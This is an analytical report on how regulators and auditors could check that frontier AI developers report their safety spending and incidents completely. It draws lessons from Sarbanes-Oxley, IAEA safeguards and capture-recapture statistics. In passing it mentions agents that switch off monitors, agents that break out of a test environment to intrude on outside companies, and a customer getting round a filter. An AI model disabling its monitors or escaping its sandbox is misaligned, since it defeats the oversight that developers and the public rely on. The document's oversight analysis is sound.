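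More categories give respondents more chances to misclassify spending. Some plants reported dust filters as pollution prevention because the filters kept dust out of the air, but they should have reported them as treatment. Becker and Shadbegian also found that a question about the share of spending on hazardous pollutants drew suspiciously round answers, such as 1, 5, 50 and 100 per cent, and the designers removed it. A developer asked to divide its spending among twenty kinds of safety work would probably guess too. Three or four categories that match its existing accounts would give better information.

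### Who disputes the figures

The tax credit is the hardest of the three rules to transfer to AI. Companies claiming the credit and AI developers reporting on their safety work both want their figures to be high. A high tax claim costs the government money, so the tax authority has a reason to challenge it. The company then has to prove its case, and in *Little Sandy Coal* it also faced a penalty. But no agency loses money if an AI developer exaggerates its safety spending. A regulator that copied the tax rules without the power and staff to contest claims would receive inflated estimates that go unchallenged.

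Research grants have the same advantage, because the government is paying for the professor's time. They also come with a written award specifying what the money is for, so the university can compare her work with it, whereas an AI developer often has to decide afterwards whether a task was for safety.

Factories had less incentive to misreport in the pollution survey. Researchers worried that they might exaggerate their costs, presumably to strengthen the case against regulation. Gallaher and colleagues found no sign of this in their interviews, though they acknowledge that plants willing to volunteer may have been unusually careful. The law also kept individual answers confidential and allowed their use only for statistics, so a factory's figure could not improve its reputation or draw attention to it. A regulator that published each developer's safety spending would lose this protection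 against inflated figures.

Reporting errors can also matter more when there are few companies. In a survey of 20,000 factories, one plant's overestimate may offset another's omission, unless the errors all run in the same direction. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so one large omission could distort the industry total. Even among RTI's 18 plants, the two utilities' missing electricity was enough to turn an apparent overestimate of operating costs into an underestimate.

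## Signed statements and outside audits

Someone has to answer for a developer's safety report, however the work is divided, and that person will have seen very little of the work it describes. Chief executives of American listed companies are in the same position with their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, still requires them to sign a statement. In it they vouch for the accounts, as far as they know, and for the system that supplied the figures.

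### How a chief executive signs for the accounts

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no false statement about anything important and no important omission that makes it misleading.

An executive whom staff keep uninformed could use the words "to their knowledge" to avoid responsibility. The Act limits this by making the same two executives responsible for the company's internal controls, the routine checks that catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people approve each large payment. They must certify that they designed these controls so that staff throughout the company and its subsidiaries bring them important information, and that they have evaluated whether the controls work. They must also tell the auditors and the board's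 audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

The Act doesn't require anyone below these two to sign, but many companies also ask the manager of each unit to sign for her part. A factory manager who knows that $4 million of her stock is water-damaged could easily leave it out of a conversation with head office. If she has to sign a statement that her stock figures are right, she must either record the damage or sign something she knows is false.

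Under section 404, management also assesses the controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor tests them and gives a separate opinion. The auditor works largely from samples. If one payment in 50 skipped its second approval, an auditor who checked 40 random payments would have about a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one that skipped it (1 − 0.98^40). With 150 payments, the chance would be about 95 per cent.

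### Work done by service firms

A company that pays another firm to run its payroll is still responsible for the payroll figures, but its auditor can't inspect every supplier. The payroll firm therefore often hires its own auditor to write one report, called a SOC 1 report, for all its customers. A Type 1 report covers whether the firm's controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Both types list what customers must do themselves, such as telling the firm when an employee leaves.

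Such a report would suit Irregular, because several developers shared its test environment. A Type 1 auditor might have approved the design, since the environment was meant to be closed off from the internet. A Type 2 auditor would have had to test whether it was. The list of customers' duties might have helped most. Anthropic traced its break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and the two companies would have had to agree in writing on who checked the connection.

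### What the rules achieved and what they cost

Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could at first delay complying with section 404, which let researchers compare them with slightly larger companies that could not. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) found that the rule led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended. But it was also costly and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's test, though not from management's assessment.

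The reports on controls have been less reliable as warnings. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Larger companies and clients of the large audit firms were less likely to have disclosed them.

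Since Rice and Weber looked only at companies whose accounts had contained errors, their result can't show how many errors the Act prevented. It suggests that a clean report on controls is weak evidence that the controls work. An AI regulator could repeat their test with little effort by reading the developer's last audit report after each serious incident and checking whether the auditor had mentioned the weakness.

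### A chain of signatures at an AI developer

A frontier developer could use the same chain. It would start with a register of every model and every use of it, including those inside the company and at contractors. Each entry would have a named owner, who would sign a return every quarter, even when there is nothing to report. Anything else would go into a log of exceptions. Four entries from an imaginary register might look like this.

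| Model and use | Owner | Signed return | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, chat assistant | Head of the assistant team | Received | Nothing to report |
| Public model, coding tool | Head of the coding team | Received | Filter loosened for one customer |
| Unreleased model, writing training code | Research manager | Received | Agent switched off a monitor |
| Unreleased model, tests at an outside firm | Head of evaluations | Missing | Not known |

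If owners reported only bad news, the first and last entries would look the same. The head of the assistant team has to write "nothing to report", so the compliance office can see that the head of evaluations hasn't answered and can call her.

The questions on the return should be about events. A manager asked whether his team has had a "critical safety incident" has to interpret a statute and will probably say no, but he can answer from memory whether an agent has switched off a monitor. The lawyers can then decide whether the event is reportable and record their reasons in the log. An auditor who reads the log will also see the events the lawyers decided not to report, which would not appear in any published document.

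At the top, the head of compliance would sign a statement that every return had come in, and the chief executive would sign one for the process as a whole. A developer with such records could show whom it had asked, which would help if it had to rely on the good-faith exception for misleading statements. Neither the Illinois Act nor the main federal bill requires such a signature from an executive.

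Signing can become a habit, and a manager with thirty returns to complete may sign them all without checking with anyone. Senior people may also use the returns to shift blame to junior staff, so the owner of each entry should be someone with the authority to stop the use of the model it describes.

An incomplete register is a worse failure. If a developer has 50 uses of its models and the register lists 40, all 40 owners can send in honest returns, and the compliance office will record a 100 per cent response rate even though a fifth of the uses are missing. The missing ten are unlikely to be typical, and will tend to be experiments that began last month or an old model that a product team never switched off. If there were two incidents among the listed uses and three among the others, the chief executive would sign a report containing two of the five.

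Signed statements might not have exposed the failure at Roche. Its patient-support programme did not feed the safety database, but every unit that reported to the database could have signed truthfully. Enron similarly kept debts in partnerships that its main accounts left out. Auditors should therefore check the register of reporting units for omissions, using records that the register's owner does not keep, before they check the returns.

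### The yearly audit in Illinois

California and New York do not require an outside audit. Ziosi and co-authors say that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating and assessing developers. In Illinois, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer picks the auditor, who needs relevant expertise but no licence.

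Under the Act, the auditor tests whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so on a literal reading the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them all. The auditor would still examine the developer's incident procedures, because the framework has to cover them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining model risks and mitigations.

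The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to make employees and contractors follow the framework. As DLA Piper (2026) points out, the Act does not define internal controls. It also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but hardly exist yet for AI safety. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether an unread monitoring alert is a serious weakness or an ordinary slip.

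The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews or access to computer systems, so an auditor who doubts that a list of models is complete may have no clear right to search the developer's servers for others.

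Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act gives officials only the redacted version, even when they ask for the report, although National Law Review says the state receives the full report. The Act provides no procedure for challenging a redaction. A developer that skips the audit risks the Act's ordinary civil penalty. A bad audit carries no separate penalty, but it may be evidence that the developer broke its own framework.

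### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require two different outside checks, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |
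| What the checker decides | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who may do it | A qualified third party | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |

The largest developers would need both signed statements and outside audits. The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. The bill is inconsistent about what the government would see. One clause gives the Commerce Department a redacted audit report, while another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

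The verifier's task is much harder than the auditor's. Practices are adequate if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The verifier might therefore have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a man-made epidemic. A second licensed verifier could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

A senior partner at the verifier would have to certify that its report is accurate and omits no material information. The certification would not be limited to what the partner knows, as a chief executive's is under section 302. The partner has some protection, because the report must also describe any limits on what the verifier could examine. That description would also show readers which parts of the company nobody had checked. The developer then has to file a response, and an important omission from it could cost the developer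 up to $1 million a day.

The bill also gives verifiers a reason to raise problems early. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. No such rule applied to the auditors of the companies that Rice and Weber studied. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

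None of this is close to becoming law. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in December on which proposals might pass.

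If Congress passed the bill as written, it would probably displace the Illinois audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law among the targets of the bill's ban on state audit rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

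Like financial reporting at a listed company, the arrangement has controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of section 302, under which named executives sign a certificate and can be punished if it is false. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. Under the four commitments, which do not mention the public, the auditors' findings go to the board.

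### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that Anthropic would go further by hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture, six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will be able to verify Anthropic's safety commitments, talk to employees and look for blind spots. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. As Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although its announcement says pooled or government funding would be better.

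Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, is stronger. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted, a right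 Illinois does not give its auditors.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Excluding customer data protects customers' privacy, but it could also hide some incidents. If a customer has found a way round a filter, the best evidence may be in that customer's conversations. A developer's lawyers decide which events to report, and privilege may prevent METR from reading their reasons.

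Anthropic's other evaluators have a narrower scope and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

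OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less, and evaluators depend on employees to learn about work that isn't in the files.

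Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Regulators send the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory when large banks get whole teams of examiners. He sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but he is surely right that six people will leave a lot unread.

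### Checking a company against its own promises

The main objection to compliance audits is that the company writes the promises it is audited against. If a framework leaves out the agents that a product team runs on an older model, an auditor could confirm that the company kept every promise without ever learning about those agents. The public would read that the company had passed its audit. The accord has the same weakness, because its auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

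The objection is weaker in Illinois, where the auditor tests compliance with the Act's requirements, including the requirement that the framework apply to the developer's frontier models. If the older model counts as a frontier model, leaving it out is a deviation that the auditor should report. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit measures the company only against the framework, so the same omission might not appear in the audit report, even though it would violate another part of the bill.

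A fuller answer is to have someone judge the framework itself. The FRONTIER Act would do this through federal minimum requirements for every framework and through the licensed verifiers, whose work would expressly cover internal use. A verifier who learned of the agents could judge the framework inadequate because it didn't cover them. Smaller developers would be subject only to the minimum requirements and the compliance audit.

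Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for auditing a company's practices as a whole rather than individual models, with deep access to unpublished information. An auditor hired to examine one model starts with what the company hands over, but an auditor of the whole company can ask what else its staff are running. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, so the proposal comes from an organisation with a stake in it.

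Judging adequacy also requires good tests, which are scarce. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model. An auditor can establish fairly reliably that a developer ran the test it promised, but much less reliably that passing the test means the model is safe.

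An auditor with the right to examine any team still has to choose which ones to examine. If a developer has 300 teams, five of which use models in ways missing from the register, an auditor who examines 30 teams at random has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If those five teams do not appear in the register at all, an auditor who examines only registered teams has no chance of finding them.

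## Finding omissions by comparing independent records

An auditor who wants to find teams missing from a developer's register needs records that somebody else keeps. Suppose the register lists 40 projects, but the developer's hosting company bills it for 47. The auditor can then ask about the extra seven, some of which may be duplicates or tests that ended within a day. Nuclear inspectors look for undeclared work in much the same way. Statisticians can also compare two lists to estimate how many events appear on neither.

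### Declarations to nuclear inspectors

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. According to IAEA training slides, inspectors check that a declaration is correct to gain assurance that nobody has diverted the declared material, and that it is complete to gain assurance that the country has no undeclared material. In 1991 the agency uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify both, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

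Inspectors start with the country's own accounts, which include a report of each change in its stocks, lists of the material at each site and design information for each plant. They compare these with evidence from outside those accounts, such as published research and dust wiped from laboratory surfaces. They also interview scientists and examine equipment.

Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's article *IAEA* (2004) explains that it obliges a country to declare considerably more of its nuclear-related activities and gives inspectors more authority to investigate undeclared sites. This matters for research because a laboratory can say its experiments use no nuclear material and so fall outside the ordinary accounts. In December 2002 and April 2003, inspectors asked to visit a South Korean laser research centre that made this claim, and South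 Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004, and inspectors entered the centre in March.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea filed its first declaration under the protocol and admitted that the claim about the laser centre was false. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. They had made only 0.2 grams, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. Bombs usually contain uranium enriched to between 80 and 90 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

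The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes four undeclared activities, including the laser work.

| Activity | When it took place | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel | 1982 | Inspectors found traces in samples taken at the reactor site |
| Enriching uranium with lasers | 2000, after related experiments from 1993 | South Korea's first declaration under the protocol |
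| Making about 154 kg of uranium metal | 1980s | Inspectors' follow-up visits |
| A chemical enrichment experiment | 1979–1981 | Inspectors asked about it after reading public sources |

The plutonium case shows that a discrepancy can take more than six years to explain. In November 1997 the agency found two particles that did not fit anything South Korea had declared. The sampling technique was fairly new, so the agency was cautious about the result and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any such work at the time. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

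Its accounts had also been wrong. A stock list dated 31 May 1982 placed a small fuel assembly inside the reactor, although scientists had dissolved it in April and May. The next year, South Korea reported that the assembly had been discarded and had never been used in a reactor.

The uranium metal was harder to check. South Korea's records agreed with its declaration, but this was weak evidence because both came from the same government. The laboratories that made the metal no longer existed, so the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced. Samples did contradict the documents in one case, when uranium said to come from a South Korean mine proved to be depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment. If an AI developer deleted its agents' activity logs after a month, an auditor would similarly have a written account and nothing to test it against.

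The South Korean government said the scientists had carried out all the experiments without its knowledge or authorisation, and that only the institute's president had approved the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* likewise reports that the institute did not tell its ministry about the enrichment until late June 2004. A diplomat close to the agency doubted the government's account, citing the number of government scientists, the expensive equipment and past efforts to deceive inspectors. Neither account is conclusive. The refusals of 2002 and 2003 fit the diplomat's view, but officials might also have refused because they believed the institute and wanted to protect its laser technology.

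In either case, South Korea had failed in its duty to report, because the duty lay with the country. The IAEA's board called the failure a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The board also said the case showed that the Additional Protocol was useful. That seems fair, though inspectors had been asking about the laser centre for 20 months before South Korea declared the enrichment, and the protocol's paperwork alone might not have led it to do so.

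### Why honest records can disagree

The US government has two records of the money it spends on research. Federal agencies report how much they have committed, and the companies, universities and laboratories that do the work, known as performers, report how much federal money they have spent. For 1998 the agencies reported about $72 billion and the performers about $67 billion. The difference led some people to suspect that the data were poor or that performers were not getting all the money.

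Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *Research and Development Funding* (2001) that the gap arose mainly because the two figures measure different things. Suppose an agency signs a three-year contract for $30 million in September 2000, and the university spends $2 million by December. The agency reports $30 million for that year and the university reports $2 million, although nobody has lost or hidden anything. GAO also found smaller possible causes:

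- Agencies, universities and companies use different accounting years.
- Agencies often count programme management as research, and performers may not.
- Statisticians had estimated about 16 per cent of the federally funded research reported for industry, because companies had left out information. In the paper industry, they had estimated 99 per cent.

The National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005) recommends a fairer comparison, using the amounts that agencies actually paid out instead of the amounts they committed. The panel estimated that this change removes half to two-thirds of the gap between agencies' and performers' figures, but its own table supports the estimate only for some years. In 2001 the change cuts the gap from $7.3 billion to $2.7 billion. In 1998 it removes only about a quarter of the gap, and in 1985, when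 performers reported more than agencies, it nearly doubles the gap.

The largest disagreement was between the Pentagon and its contractors. In a small test described by the National Research Council, researchers checked how companies had classified projects that the Pentagon counted as research and development. Two-thirds of the companies did not consider most of this work to be research they should report. Mergers may have made the problem worse. Pentagon officials believed that the job cuts that came with them had removed the office staff who knew how to complete the surveys.

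The gap later grew to almost $21 billion in 2007, or 16 per cent of what agencies reported, and was $15 billion in 2015, according to the National Science Board's *Tracking R&D Expenditures* (2018). The board, which governs the National Science Foundation, found that several investigations had produced insights but no conclusive explanation. The foundation's statistics centre, NCSES, says in *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) that better survey methods and revised definitions have since made the gap "less apparent". Some of it seems to remain. In 2017 dollars, agencies committed $152.4 billion in 2023, according to NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, while another NCSES publication gives $142 billion based on performers' reports. The difference is about 7 per cent, though the two figures may cover slightly different periods.

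GAO said that performers' spending does not provide a check on agencies' figures. That is true of the national totals, but comparing agencies' and performers' records of the same contracts, as the small Pentagon test did, showed one reason the totals differed. A regulator comparing a developer's payments to outside evaluators with the evaluators' receipts should therefore ask for individual contracts and tell both sides which dates and definitions to use.

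### Estimating what both lists miss

Once someone has matched individual events on two lists, they can estimate how many events are on neither. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If 60 per cent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60 per cent of the population.

Suppose a developer's log contains 60 incidents and a second source, such as reports from affected organisations, contains 40. An auditor finds 24 incidents in both. The log has therefore caught 24 of the second source's 40, or 60 per cent. If it has also caught 60 per cent of all incidents, the total is

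*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of incidents on both. The lists contain 76 different incidents between them (60 + 40 − 24), so about 24 are on neither. In the model of completeness, the 60 per cent is an estimate of *R*, the share of required matters that staff record, provided that the second source contains only reportable incidents.

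The estimate depends on four assumptions. The first is that both lists cover the same set of events. If ten of the 40 outside reports concern another company's agents, they cannot match any entry in the log. The correct calculation is 60 × 30 ÷ 24 = 75, so the auditor has overestimated the total by a third. The second is that the auditor has matched the events correctly. If she overlooks four matches, *m* falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 120.

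The method also assumes that every event has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Suppose each list includes 80 per cent of 50 conspicuous incidents and 20 per cent of 50 quiet ones. Each list then has 50 incidents and the two share about 34, so the estimate is about 74 when the true total is 100. The formula leaves out many of the quiet incidents, which the auditor most needs to know about.

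Finally, the lists have to be independent, meaning that an event's appearance on one does not change its chance of appearing on the other. If a customer's complaint prompts the developer to make a log entry, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the log looks more complete than it is. Statisticians measure this dependence with an odds ratio. In the example, the log contains 24 of the second source's incidents and misses 16, so the odds that an incident from that source is in the log are 1.5. If the odds ratio is 3, the odds for incidents outside the second source are only 0.5.

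| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total | Share in the developer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 | 68% |
| 1 (independent lists) | 24 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 72 | 148 | 41% |
| 5 | 120 | 196 | 31% |

A ratio below 1 is possible if, for example, employees go to the authorities mainly about incidents the company failed to log. The auditor cannot tell from two lists alone which row is right, and needs a third list or other evidence about how the two sources influence each other.

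The estimate is unreliable when the numbers are small, even if all four assumptions hold. If lists of 60 and 40 incidents share 24, the estimate is 100, with a usual margin of error of about 20 either way. If lists of six and four incidents share two, the estimate is 12, but one more match would make it 8 and one fewer would make it 24.

### Missing workplace injuries

The United States has two large lists of workplace injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every year, and state workers' compensation systems record claims from injured workers. In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden and Ozonoff (2008) matched the two sets of records in six states for 1998 to 2001.

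In Minnesota the survey data represented 117,154 injuries and the claims data 112,251, with 75,916 in both. The formula gives a total of about 173,000, of which nearly 20,000 are on neither list. Boden and Ozonoff also adjusted their estimates for workers' age and sex, injury type, industry and employer size, but this made little difference.

| State | In the survey | In the claims | In at least one | In at least one, if the odds ratio is 5 |
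|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 93% | 96% | 86% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| Oregon | 56% | 77% | 88% | 68% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 75% | 92% | 74% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 67% | 84% | 57% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 65% | 87% | 67% |

If the lists were independent, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries across the six states, the claims systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were on neither list. But the lists probably were not independent. The same employee may handle both the survey and the claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either. The true undercount was therefore probably larger.

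In five of the six states, the claims were more complete than the survey. Boden and Ozonoff suggest some reasons. A worker loses benefits if nobody files a claim, but loses nothing if the employer leaves the injury out of the log the survey relies on. Keeping that log is usually a minor task for the person who does it, and some employers may fear that high numbers will bring inspectors. The survey's coverage ranged from 51 to 76 per cent even though its rules were the same nationwide, so a uniform reporting form does not guarantee that reports will be equally complete.

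The two lists were hard to match because the survey covers individual sites, while workers' compensation systems typically record claims by company. A claim with no match might therefore have come from a site outside the survey. Boden and Ozonoff adjusted for this by assuming that all of a company's sites had the same rates of injury and reporting. They excluded temporary employment agencies because the agency may report an injury to one system while the workplace reports it to the other. An incident at an AI developer's contractor could likewise appear under two company names.

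*Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), published in the bureau's own journal, notes estimates of the undercount from 20 to 70 per cent and a continuing debate about whether it is significant at all. *Comparing Workers’ Compensation claims with establishments’ responses to the SOII* (Nestoriak and Pierce, 2009), published in the same journal, examines the six-state study.

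In a later study, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden tested how much the result depended on the method. He matched California's records for 2007 and 2008, then varied how he identified companies with several sites, which claims he included, and whether he counted doubtful pairs of records as matches. When he assumed the lists were independent, the survey's estimated coverage stayed between 42.4 and 49 per cent. Allowing for dependence between the lists changed the results most, lowering the estimated coverage further. The survey almost certainly missed many injuries, but the exact share remains uncertain.

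### Second records for frontier AI

A regulator could compare a developer's reports with records that the developer's reporting office did not write. Before SB 53 became law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Each of these can produce such records.

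| Record | What it could expose | Why it may share the developer's gaps | California's access under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host's bills and computing logs | Projects missing from the register; odd network traffic | Some developers run their own computers | No routine access |
| Evaluators' files | Incidents during outside tests | The developer decides which models and systems the evaluator sees | No routine access |
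| Reports from staff | Events that managers did not pass on | The same engineer may supply both records | Only if an employee goes to the authorities |
| Reports from victims | Break-ins and misuse of a model | Victims overlook the same quiet attacks | Members of the public may report incidents |
| Filings in other jurisdictions | Incidents that the developer reported elsewhere | The same lawyers may prepare every filing | Depends on other governments |

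Computing records are probably the best place to look for unregistered projects. Suppose the projects on a developer's register account for 9.2 million chip-hours in a quarter, but its cloud host billed it for 10 million. The missing 800,000 may be idle time, failed jobs or a project that nobody registered. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing hours amount to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 1 per cent of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer could not have trained a frontier model from scratch in those hours, but it could have fine-tuned an existing one or run agents.

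The same bill would be of little use for finding incidents. A test in which an agent breaks into another company might use 500 chip-hours, far too few to notice among 10 million. An auditor would need the network logs, which show what the agent connected to. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no bill, and the auditor would need another record that the developer does not produce itself, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings.

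Victims' reports seem more independent because a victim has its own reasons to complain, as an injured worker does, but victims can also miss intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after the break-ins at Irregular had noticed nothing. If developers and victims both tend to overlook quiet intrusions, their lists will overlap heavily on the obvious ones, and an auditor using the formula will underestimate the total. Searching network logs for connections to outside systems would produce a better second list, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the attack at the time.

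Evaluators' files can also link several developers. With Irregular's customer list, a regulator could have asked each customer about the open internet connection.

A developer's filings in other jurisdictions are easy to compare but hard to interpret. Ziosi and co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, so there will be more filings to compare. These will differ partly because the laws differ. For example, a theft of model weights that injures nobody need appear only in the European filing. Officials should first remove events that only one law covers, or they will mistake differences in law for omissions. They should also expect the filings to be strongly dependent, since an incident the developer never learned of will be missing from all of them.

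The formula will rarely be reliable for the most serious incidents because there will be few of them. If the developer's log has six incidents and an outside source has four, officials will learn more by investigating each incident that appears in only one of them than by estimating a total.

### What regulators can obtain

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand records, so California would have to rely on its Attorney General's subpoenas. An investigator normally needs some suspicion to begin, but comparing records is most valuable when nobody suspects anything. To compare records routinely, a state would need a law requiring hosts and evaluators to keep certain records and hand them over each year.

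The auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 could probably ask for cloud bills, but would get them from the developer. Bills sent directly by the cloud provider are better evidence because the developer can't alter or remove any of them first. Nuclear inspectors collect their own samples for the same reason.

Privacy and trade secrecy are obstacles to comparing records. Computing logs could reveal a developer's research strategy, network logs can contain customers' data, and descriptions of a break-in may help other attackers if they leak from a regulator's systems. Victims may also want to keep a hack secret.

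Boden and Ozonoff obtained names and dates of injury from both the bureau and the states, under strict confidentiality rules, and published only statistics. An AI regulator could similarly appoint a neutral body to hold both lists and pass on only the entries that do not match. In the example of 40 registered and 47 billed projects, officials would see only the seven unmatched names. The host would need to provide only each project's name, dates and chip-hours, not any of the developer's work.

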